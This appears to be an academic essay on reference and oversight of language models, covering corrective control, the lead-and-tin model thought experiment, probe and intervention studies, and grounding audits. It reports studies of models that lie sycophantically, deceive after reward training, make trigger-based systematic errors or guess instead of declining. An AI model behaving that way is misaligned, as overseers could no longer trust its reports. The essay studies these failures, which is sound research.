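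Reynolds also expects a text-trained model to preserve the general patterns of a subject better than its individual records. It may describe lead poisoning accurately and then invent a study's title and authors. This is a particular problem for an overseer, who would use the title to find the study. Letting the model search real records should help, though a search can also fail by returning last year's guideline or half of a table.

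### What it takes to correct a new error

Answerability alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix an error. Reynolds reserves the term *corrective control* for a system that can detect and repair new errors while the system is in use. This system includes the model and any records, instruments, programs and people that can still affect the report. It needs five features to have corrective control.

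| Feature | What it requires | How the laboratory could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Target access | Differences in the sample make a difference to something in the system. | Nobody kept any of the sample. |
| Detectability | The system can register a mismatch by some standard. | A second reading arrives, but nobody compares it with the report. |
| Independence of the check | The check doesn't just repeat the original error. | The technician repeats the test on the same badly calibrated spectrometer. |
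| Attribution | The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response. | The total for forty samples is too high, and nothing shows which report is wrong. |
| Effective uptake | The system can make a correction in time to matter. | The right figure arrives after the doctor has treated the patient. |

A laboratory needs at least a little of each feature, and the features have to connect. Even an excellent spectrometer won't lead to any corrections if the only person who can withdraw reports never sees its readings. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when the thermometer has drifted. If everyone ignores the warnings, the system has the first four features but still can't correct itself.

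Independence is probably the hardest to judge from outside. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 lead reports wrong, and the laboratory can choose between two checking programs that each judge 90 of the 100 correctly. If one program's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, it will miss about one of the ten wrong reports and raise about nine false alarms. If the other program is wrong on exactly the reports the model got wrong, it will miss all ten but raise no false alarms, so the staff may prefer it.

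A checker's mistakes may not be independent of the model's, even if the two were trained separately. Reynolds discusses a coding agent from Anthropic whose proposed actions go through a classifier, which can block those it judges destructive or irreversible. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the working environment, which may have made its errors less like the agent's, but nobody had measured whether it did. An overseer also can't judge corrective control by counting corrections, because a very accurate laboratory may rarely need to make any, while a mediocre checker can make many if the model it checks is bad.

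### A check that ran during training

Suppose a developer rewarded the model for matching spectrometer readings on thousands of samples. During training, the model lost the reward when it gave a wrong figure, and its weights changed in response. All five features could have been present if the readings were good and the signal was specific enough. Reynolds accepts that such training can exercise corrective control, and that it strengthens inherited answerability more than a rater's approval would, because the corrections came from the samples.

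Then the developer releases the model and disconnects the spectrometer. Training with the spectrometer may have made the model much more accurate, but if it gets today's sample wrong, nothing lowers a reward or changes the figure.

A developer can also keep running the check after training. Many coding systems run tests on a program during use, show the model the ones that failed and let it try again. These can be the same tests that supplied the reward in training. An overseer who reads that a model "was trained with verified rewards" should ask whether the verifier is still running and whether it covers the question at hand, since unit tests won't find a mistake about lead.

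### Two models with the same weights

A model's history can affect what its words refer to without affecting how it behaves. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroying Davidson and, by chance, rearranging the molecules of a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, "Swampman", walks home, greets Davidson's friends and carries on writing his articles. Davidson thought that Swampman's words would mean nothing, because nothing in its past connected them with the things they seemed to be about.

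Coelho Mollo and Millière's model that gets its weights by luck is the nearest equivalent, since it also has no relevant history. A case in which two models have proper but different histories is more useful to an overseer.

Suppose two laboratories each track a contaminant they call K-7, which is lead in one laboratory and tin in the other. By coincidence, their reports are identical. Each laboratory fine-tunes a copy of the same model on its own reports, with the same settings and in the same order, so the two models end up with identical weights. Let's call them the lead model and the tin model.

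On a causal-historical account, "K-7" refers to lead when the lead model writes it and to tin when the tin model does, because each laboratory gave the name to a different metal. Teleosemantics should give the same result for the models' internal states, since one training process rewarded agreement with measurements of lead and the other with measurements of tin.

If both models receive the same description of a vial that contains 3.2 mg of lead and no tin, both write, "This vial contains 3.2 mg of K-7." The report is true when the lead model writes it and false when the tin model does. No test of the models alone can show this difference, because with the same settings they give the same answer to every prompt, a probe finds the same activations in both, and altering those activations in the same way has the same effect on both outputs.

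Someone who measures both metals in the vial, and knows from each laboratory's records what "K-7" names there, will find that one report is right and the other wrong. Reference determines which measurement to compare with each report, but it doesn't make either report easier to check, because a technician still needs the vial.

### Why the history still counts as evidence

How a developer trained a model is evidence about what sort of weights it probably has. An overseer can use this evidence because they have tested the model on only some questions and have to rely on it for others, including some that nobody can check. Identical models behave identically whatever their past, so the past wouldn't matter to someone who already knew how the weights would answer every question and what the right answers were.

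Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the developer directed the training at the facts, for example by correcting raters' labels from instrument readings. If so, it expects the model to be right about 90 per cent of uncheckable questions. Otherwise it expects 60 per cent. Overall, it should expect

$$0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.81.$$

If the laboratory relies on 1,000 reports, either about 100 or about 400 will be wrong, and it doesn't know which. The errors are correlated because they depend on the same training, so the laboratory should not expect 81 correct reports in every 100.

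This can make the training records valuable. Suppose the laboratory gains £100 by acting on a correct report and loses £400 by acting on a wrong one. At 81 per cent accuracy, it gains an average of £81 − £76, or £5 a report. At 90 per cent it gains £50 a report, and at 60 per cent it loses £100. If the records showed which kind of training the model had, the laboratory could act on its reports only if the training was the kind that gives 90 per cent accuracy. It would then expect to gain 0.7 × £50, or £35 a report, instead of £5, so it would be worth paying up to £30 a report to see the records.

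A good score on ordinary questions wouldn't necessarily help. If both kinds of training produce models that get 95 per cent on the questions people can check, that score doesn't change the 0.7. The human simulator poses this problem because it gives the same answers as the honest reporter wherever people know the answer.

According to the argument from selection, training directed at the facts can give a model's states reference. The same training should also tend to make the model more accurate, so someone who learns that a state refers because of that training has some evidence for its reports. But that evidence comes from the training. If "lead" refers only because the model inherited the word from English, as Koch holds, then it refers in the badly trained model too, and knowing that it refers doesn't help the laboratory judge whether to expect 90 per cent accuracy or 60.

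Reynolds adds that a history of checks and corrections counts as evidence only where it helps predict the errors a system makes now, or how well it will hold up when conditions change. A hospital can copy another hospital's surgical checklist without getting the same results, because those results also depended on the teamwork and coaching around the checklist. Even with excellent records, the laboratory can judge only how much to rely on the model in general, not which of today's reports has a misplaced decimal point.

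### Can a model report its own content?

If history fixes reference, asking the model what its words refer to, instead of checking the records, raises a general difficulty. Philosophers have argued about this difficulty in the case of people since the 1980s.

In one version, called *slow switching*, someone moves you from Earth to Twin Earth in your sleep. On the first morning, your word "water" still refers to H₂O, so you are mistaken when you point at a river of XYZ and call it water. Most externalists think that after you have spent twenty years drinking XYZ and talking about it with your neighbours, your word refers to XYZ, though you wouldn't have noticed the change.

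Tyler Burge argued that you would still know, in one sense, what you were thinking. When you think "I am thinking that water is wet", you use the very concept you are describing, so you can't pick the wrong one. Paul Boghossian objected. If someone told you about the switch and asked which liquid you were thinking about on a certain day years ago, you couldn't answer, although you would seem to have forgotten nothing. Perhaps, then, you didn't know on the day either.

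A model is in much the same position. It can safely write "By 'K-7' I mean K-7", but that doesn't help an overseer. "By 'K-7' I mean lead" would help, but it can be false. Suppose the model learned that sentence from the lead laboratory's documents, and the tin laboratory then bought the model and fine-tuned it on its own reports for a year. At some point "K-7" would plausibly come to refer to tin, while the model still said it meant lead.

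Michael McKinsey raised a second difficulty in 1991. It starts from the idea that we can know our own thoughts without investigating the world.

1. I can know, just by reflecting, that I am thinking about water.
2. I can know, just by doing philosophy, that nobody can think about water unless they or their community have had contact with it.
3. So I can know from my armchair that there is, or has been, water.

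The conclusion is absurd, since finding out whether there is water requires observation. Some philosophers reject the first premise, at least as a claim about knowing exactly *which* thought one is having. Others reject the second, because a community might have a meaningful word for a liquid that turns out not to exist, as astronomers had the name "Vulcan" for a planet that does not exist. Others accept both premises but deny that anyone could first learn from them that there is water, because anyone who reasons this way has already assumed it.

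The two identical models show why an overseer should be wary whichever reply is best. Suppose the lead model writes, "My internal state is about lead. It could be about lead only if my training connected it with lead. So my training did." Every sentence may be true. But the tin model writes the same thing in response to the same prompt, and it is wrong. Since either history would have produced the same text, the text can't be evidence for one over the other.

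A model can still know, or at least correctly report, something about its training if its developer told it, just as most people know their date of birth only from their parents and paperwork. But an overseer who relies on such a report is relying indirectly on the developer's documents, and would do better to read them.

### Proofs and guesses

The trustworthiness of some of the most trustworthy AI output does not depend on what its words refer to. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been "exhaustively checked" down to the foundations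 of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The proof would be just as good if a program had produced the same file by picking characters at random.

Meaning does matter when people check that the formal statement expresses the intended hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how people certified the result within a day, and checking the proof was only part of the work. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem proved by the code exactly matched the library's statement, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Using several checkers is sensible because Lean has had a bug that could let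 a false proof through. In Reynolds's terms, the checks were fairly independent of one another and of the proof's author.

So the experts, but not Claude, had to know that the formal statement meant the Riemann hypothesis. When people don't check what the formal statement means, "checked in Lean" can mislead them. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who trusted the main theorem because of the code would be relying on a check of a different statement.

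Reynolds contrasts mathematics with the lead assay, because a proof checker can correct errors without access to physical things. No such program can establish from the text alone that "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is true. For most reports about the world, an overseer has to depend on measurement or on the model's general reliability.

Reliability varies a great deal between models whose words presumably refer equally well. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them factual questions on many subjects, allows them to decline, and measures how often each model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November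 2026) gives 59 per cent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one model answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra did.

These rates greatly affect how much an overseer can rely on an answer. The third row below shows a hypothetical model that knows as much as Gemini 4 Carbon but guesses half the time.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are right |
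|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Imaginary model | 58 | 21 | 21 | 73% |

Someone who can't check an answer should care most about the last column, and Argon does best there even though it is less accurate than Carbon. The rate of guessing can also change quickly from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. It would be strange to explain this drop by saying that more of GPT-6 Astra's words had referents.

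When a model declines a question, the overseer also learns where someone needs to measure. But Artificial Analysis could calculate these rates only because it already had the right answers. A laboratory that asks a model about a sample nobody kept has to assume that the model guesses about as often there as it did on the test.

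## Designing tests for reference gained in training

The lead model and the tin model behave identically, so no test of a model on its own can establish what its words refer to. Experiments can answer narrower questions: what one of the model's internal states tracks, whether the model uses that state, and whether post-training is responsible for either. Working out what the answers imply about reference then requires a theory of reference. These answers matter most to the argument from selection.

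In the table, a base model is one that has had only pre-training, and the tests get stronger from top to bottom.

| Test | What a positive result shows | Has anyone run it on language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's states contain certain information | Yes, often |
| Intervention | The model uses a state that contains the information | Yes, often |
| Comparing a base model with its post-trained version | Something changed during post-training | Yes |
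| Training copies of one model on different labels | The source of the labels made the difference | Only in related forms |

### What a probe can find

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) surveyed early experiments in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and matched them to philosophers' conditions on representation. Probes bear on the condition that a system's states carry information. In the survey's main example, probes given only Othello-GPT's activations misclassified 1.7 per cent of the board's squares.

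Goldstein and Levinstein also explain how a probe could mislead us. The activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and compute the board from that list. The board would then be represented in the probe but not in the model.

A truth probe is usually a direction in the space of activations, chosen so that true statements lie further along it than false ones. If the researchers chose it using statements like "Paris is in France", it may equally be a direction for what people believe, or for what encyclopedias tend to contain. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to the prompt, even a simple one to judge correctness, could change the direction. For some factual tasks, the directions with and without instructions were almost unrelated. So if a truth probe stops working after post-training,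 the only cause may be that somebody reworded the prompt.

### Showing that the model uses the information

Changing a model's activations, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, can show whether it uses a state. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes an experiment of this kind by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They gave a model an example about France and then asked it for the capital of Poland. At certain layers the model added a vector to its activations that changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other prompts, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so it can't be the whole mechanism, but the model was clearly using something like a general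 relation between countries and capitals.

It is less clear what that relation corresponds to outside the model. Williams is interested in *structural correspondences*, where the relations among a model's states mirror those among other things. For example, a model's states for "violet" and "turquoise" may differ in much the way the colours do. Such correspondences are easy to find, so Williams sets two conditions that a correspondence must meet before it can ground representation.

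The first is that later processing responds to the relations among the states. If the neurons in your brain differed slightly in colour, their colours might happen to match some pattern in your surroundings. The colours still wouldn't represent that pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

The match must also help explain why the system succeeds at its task. The distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances between its own states, but their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

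When testing whether a language model's states match the world, the main alternative to rule out is that they match the statistics of text. For example, its states for countries and cities might match the actual capitals, or they might match the cities that writers most often mention with each country. These are usually the same, but many texts pair Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. Williams suggests adjusting the model's activations to match the capitals more closely and, separately, to match the most often mentioned cities more closely. The model is relying on whichever match improves its performance more.

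The right measure of a model's performance depends on its training. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A base model that answers "Warsaw" is still predicting text well, but a model fine-tuned to be truthful makes a mistake if it gives the same answer. Williams criticizes an experiment by Chen and colleagues for using the wrong measure. They shifted two models' states for cities towards or away from the cities' real coordinates, and found that shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the right country. But both models had only had pre-training, so the researchers should have measured how well the models predicted text. The researchers also didn't test the rival pattern.

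Williams assumes that preference tuning selects for answers that match the facts. It may instead select for answers that match raters' beliefs, so the comparison for a post-trained model should include a third pattern, the cities that its raters believe are capitals.

### Before and after post-training

The obvious way to find out what post-training adds is to compare a model before and after it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first located the activations that mattered when the model judged a statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" by copying activations from a true statement into the processing of a false one, one position at a time, and noting where this pushed the answer from "false" towards "true". In Llama, the maps of these activations for the base and post-trained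 versions had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

They also compared the truth directions of the base and post-trained models. On statements about which country a city is in, a probe trained on the base model classified the post-trained model's activations with 95.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.7 per cent for a probe trained on the post-trained model. Across six subjects, the accuracy of the two kinds of probe differed by at most 3.8 percentage points. Adding the base model's truth direction to the post-trained model's activations flipped the post-trained model's verdicts about as well as adding its own truth direction did.

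The method can detect a change when there is one. The post-trained Llama refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. When Du and colleagues removed its own refusal direction, the rate fell to 1 per cent, but when they removed the direction they had found in the base model, the rate fell only to 95 per cent.

The results don't show that post-training contributes nothing to what these states represent. Training may have maintained the truth direction without changing it, as natural selection does with hearts. Activations copied from the post-trained model into the base model often had no effect, so some representations were also new. The statements were also too simple to separate truth from common belief.

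In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied examples where the true answer differed from the one a user would approve of. They tested whether probes trained on other kinds of true and false statement could detect when a model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen honest answer above a randomly chosen dishonest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 in the chat version of the larger model and 0.59 in that of the smaller. Post-training seems to have separated sycophantic lying from other falsehoods in the models' internal representations as well as in their answers.

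Ying and colleagues also found directions that separated true from false in every kind of example. But pushing activations along the most general one made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing them along directions specific to one subject improved the answers. The general direction may contain information that the model doesn't use, which probes alone would not have shown.

Post-training can also change what a model reports more than it changes what the model has registered. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the association between the facts available to a model and its explicit claims, on a scale from 0 to 1. After RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, the association fell from 0.575 to 0.269, although the model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it was no more confused about the facts than before. Someone who tested only the model's claims might conclude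 that it no longer had states that tracked those facts.

These comparisons are easy to misread if the two models also behave differently. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth probe scored 0.000 on a version of Llama that had learned to deceive through rewards, and at least 0.985 on one that was only instructed to deceive. The first model's inverted score was due to how consistently it deceived, not to the reward training. The instructed model had deceived less reliably, and when instructed models deceived every time, the probe's scores were inverted for them too.

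Commercial post-training also changes style, format and willingness to refuse, so a test of whether the source of the labels matters must change only the labels.

### An experiment with two sets of labels

Suppose a museum has measured the lead in the glazes of thousands of pots. Whether a glaze contains lead depends on which workshop made the pot. The museum's volunteers don't know this, and they all believe that green glazes contain lead and white ones don't. Their rule happens to give the right answer for about 80 per cent of the pots. For the experiment, a researcher writes a question about each pot that states its colour and workshop and asks whether the glaze contains lead.

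1. Make ten copies of one base model.
2. Tune five copies on 5,000 questions, using DPO to favour the answer, yes or no, that matches the museum's measurements.
3. Tune the other five on the same questions in the same order, favouring the volunteers' answers. The two sets of labels differ on about 1,000 questions.
4. Test every copy on 200 new pots about which the measurements and the volunteers disagree. Half are green pots without lead, and half are white pots with it.

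Step 4 leaves out the pots that the volunteers are right about, since both sets of labels agree on them.

Two hundred questions are enough to see a large effect. If a copy agrees with the measurements on a proportion $p$ of them, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{200}} \le \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or at most about 3.5 percentage points. If one copy agreed with the measurements on 85 per cent of the test pots and another on 15 per cent, luck in the choice of pots couldn't explain the gap.

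That calculation treats the pots as independent. If the 200 pots came from only ten workshops, with 20 pots from each, a copy that was wrong about a workshop would tend to be wrong about all its pots. With a correlation of 0.2 between pots from the same workshop, the standard error would rise by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 19 \times 0.2} \approx 2.2$, to nearly 8 points. Using a hundred workshops would be better. The researcher also needs several copies for each set of labels, because two training runs on the same data can give different results.

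The base model may already have learned something about lead in pottery. The researcher can replace the workshops' names with code numbers, so that the model can't use the names to work out which workshops used lead, and test the base model on the 200 questions before any tuning. If its answers reflect the volunteers' belief about green glazes, as they might, a second version of the experiment should use raters with the opposite belief. The researcher could also tune a few extra copies on only the 4,000 questions where the two sets of labels agree. Their answers to the test questions would show which rule the model learns when the labels fit both, which is the human simulator problem on a small scale.

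Style is easy to control because every answer is "yes" or "no". If the volunteers wrote full sentences, the copies might learn to imitate their tone, and a warmer answer could look like a different belief. All the copies should get identical prompts, with no hint about where the labels came from.

Leakage, where something in the test questions reveals the labels, is harder to rule out. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes two small models fine-tuned to find the step at which a task had gone wrong. Both got at least 310 of 311 unseen cases right. When the researchers extended the records without changing the faulty step, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The models had evidently learned something about the records that happened to predict the labels.

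The museum could run a similar check by changing "green" to "white" in a description without changing the workshop. A copy that tracks lead should give the same answer, and one that tracks the volunteers' belief should reverse its answer.

### What the results would mean

The most informative result would be for each group of copies to follow its own labels on the test pots. If all the copies followed the measurements, that would suggest leakage or prior knowledge. They might also all follow the volunteers' labels, perhaps because colour is easier to learn than a hundred workshop codes and is right for most pots.

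| Theory | The copies split | All follow the measurements | All follow the volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited reference (Koch) | "Lead" refers to lead in every copy, and half the copies are unreliable about it | "Lead" refers to lead in every copy | "Lead" refers to lead in every copy |
| Selection history | The measurements gave some states the function of tracking lead, and the volunteers' labels gave others the function of tracking a belief about lead | The difference in labels didn't matter, so whatever made the states track lead probably came earlier | There is no sign that labels from measurements gave any state the function of tracking lead |
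| Deployment function | If the museum uses the copies to find lead, those trained by the volunteers malfunction | All the copies work | All the copies malfunction |
| Missing intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | No copy's words mean anything | No copy's words mean anything | No copy's words mean anything |

Only the argument from selection includes a claim about training that these results could count against. Under the theories in the first and last rows, the results make no difference to whether the words refer, although the two theories completely disagree on the answer. The results also bear on the paper presented at ICML, which holds that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs. A split would support this claim for the copies trained by the volunteers, but the copies trained on measurements would be an exception.

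Even a clean split wouldn't solve the frog's problem, and neither would more test questions. The copies trained on measurements can detect lead only by identifying the workshop, so their states could represent either one. Neander would probably say they represent the workshop, since that is all the model can distinguish. On Shea's view, they represent lead, since tracking the workshop earned rewards only because some workshops used lead.

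A split in the answers also wouldn't reveal whether the copies trained by the volunteers represented the truth internally but gave a different answer. In the closest existing experiment, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best probe of the models' activations recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probe. So a model can give the wrong answer while its activations still contain the right one.

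The errors in that experiment came from a cue in the prompt, not from separate groups of raters, so it doesn't show what the source of the labels contributes. But it suggests a useful addition to the museum's experiment. With coded workshops, the copies trained by the volunteers can't learn which glazes contain lead. A second version could keep the real names. If the base model knew something about the workshops, a probe could look for that knowledge after the volunteers' labels had taught the model to ignore it. Testing whether the knowledge still affected anything would then require an intervention.

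### Reynolds's tests of correction

An overseer may care more about whether the deployed system can catch a new mistake than about what gave a state its content. Reynolds proposes three experiments on whether a system can catch such mistakes. They test how the system gets and uses information, not whether its words refer.

One compares access to records with access to measurements. A medical system would answer some questions that depend on records, such as what a guideline recommends, and others that depend on a particular patient's condition today. Reynolds predicts that searching the records should mainly help with the first kind and a measuring tool with the second. Suppose these were the results:

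| Percentage correct | Neither | Records only | Measuring tool only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about guidelines | 60 | 85 | 61 |
| Questions about the patient | 50 | 52 | 80 |

Records would have added 25 points on questions about guidelines and 2 on questions about patients, while the tool would have added 1 point on guidelines and 30 on patients. This is the pattern Reynolds expects. If records had helped about equally with both kinds of question, that would count against his distinction.

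Another experiment compares two checking programs, one developed from the same model as the system it checks and one trained separately. The programs must have the same information and be equally accurate on their own, and the system must respond to their objections in the same way. Reynolds predicts that the program less likely to be wrong when the system is wrong will be more useful, and that this may not be the separately trained one.

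In the last experiment, one system has a frozen copy of a record and another has a live connection to it. They should do equally well until someone changes the record, after which only the system with the live connection should give the new answer.

A sceptic could say that these results show only that systems do better with more relevant information. Reynolds accepts that this simpler account also predicts the results about records and measurements. The experiment with two checkers is harder to explain this way, because both checkers have the same information. But the sceptic could then count only the information that a checker adds to what the system already had, and this version can predict the difference.

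Reynolds concludes that experiments on behaviour alone cannot rule out an account based on information if "information" may include everything that helps a system give a good answer, such as the independence of its checks and what it does with their results. Such an account can fit any pattern of behaviour. Researchers therefore also need evidence about how the system is built, and they have to fix each account's predictions before anyone sees the results. Reynolds says that researchers should prefer a simpler account to his own if it is fixed in advance and predicts behaviour on new combinations of tools and tasks equally well.

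So far he has only run simulations, which check the method of comparing the accounts.

- In World A, he builds in a difference in whether systems act on corrections and leaves it out of the rival account. The analysis should find it.
- In World B, the simpler account is good enough.
- In World C, the architecture really does determine the results, but the measurements are too noisy for his account to be of any use.
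- In World D, his account predicts repairs better without helping anyone choose which tool to add.

To his credit, three of the four worlds represent ways his account could fail. But he chose how each world works, and he acknowledges that simulated data can't show which world real systems resemble. The experiments with records, checkers and live connections remain proposals.

### Auditing a claim of grounding

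Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, try to put most of these kinds of evidence into one procedure. The auditor first declares what each symbol should mean and how to measure mistakes. The audit then reports several results separately:

- whether the relevant mechanisms belong to the system, and whether it learned them;
- whether single words and combinations of words have the declared meanings;
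- how much those meanings shift under small disturbances;
- whether the system handles new combinations;
- whether a given mechanism contributes to success now, and whether training kept it for that reason.

The last item is the one that matters for reference gained in training. The auditor measures a mechanism's present contribution by switching it off:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{on}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{off}).$$

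The historical half gets a separate verdict. It is "certified" if the evidence shows that the contribution helps explain why training kept the mechanism, "failed" if the evidence shows that it doesn't, and "uncertified" if the evidence shows neither.

In one trial, Quigley and Maynard audited an agent that moves around a flat 10-by-10 world in response to commands such as BLUE EAST, which means one step east of the blue landmark. It carried out seven of eight commands. Switching off the part that takes in the direction word made it fail all eight, an effect of 7/8. The command it had originally failed was RED WEST, one of two combinations it had never met in training. It ended up 0.58 units from the target, and success required being within 0.5. It would have succeeded if it had added its own meanings for RED and WEST. Separate results are useful here because an overall success rate would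 not have shown that the agent failed on a new combination of words.

They also audited word2vec, an early system that turns words into vectors. The intact system put pairs of words in the same order of relatedness as people did 78.7 per cent of the time. Shuffling which vector belonged to which word reduced this to 49.5 per cent, about chance. Removing the ten main dimensions of variation reduced it only to 74.3 per cent, a drop too small to meet the standard they had set. So a mechanism's measured contribution depends heavily on what the auditor switches off. A mechanism can also look unimportant because another one takes over when it is removed.

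In both audits, the historical half came out as "uncertified". Quigley and Maynard hadn't run any of the historical controls they recommend, such as retraining with altered rewards. The experiment with two sets of labels would be one such control. They haven't audited a large language model, but they say an audit would have to establish whether, in preference tuning, feedback about success in the world helped to keep the mechanism in question.

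They also doubt that training counts as selection without further argument. Natural selection keeps some of the variants that already exist, whereas gradient descent calculates a change and makes it. Goldstein and Levinstein, by contrast, think that the way developers train language models satisfies the theories that require selection. The museum's experiment could show that the source of the labels affected a state, but not whether that kind of effect is selection. Training many copies and keeping only the best would be selection on anyone's definition, but it would be odd if that last step made the word "lead" refer.

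The framework's main strength is that it doesn't accept good performance as a substitute for evidence about a model's history. It would also distinguish the lead model from the tin model, since their training records differ. Its main weakness is that the auditor sets the standard. One auditor could declare that the copies' answers should match the amount of lead, and another that they should match what the volunteers believe. Both could report success on the 80 per cent of pots where the volunteers' beliefs match the amount of lead. Quigley and Maynard accept that someone has to justify the standard separately. They also didn't declare most of the pass marks in their own trials, so many of the results are measurements that can't be classed as passes or failures.

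Certifying a commercial model's history would take training records, versions of the model saved during training, and enough computing power to repeat parts of that training with different labels. Usually only the developer has these, so an outside auditor will often be unable to certify the history.
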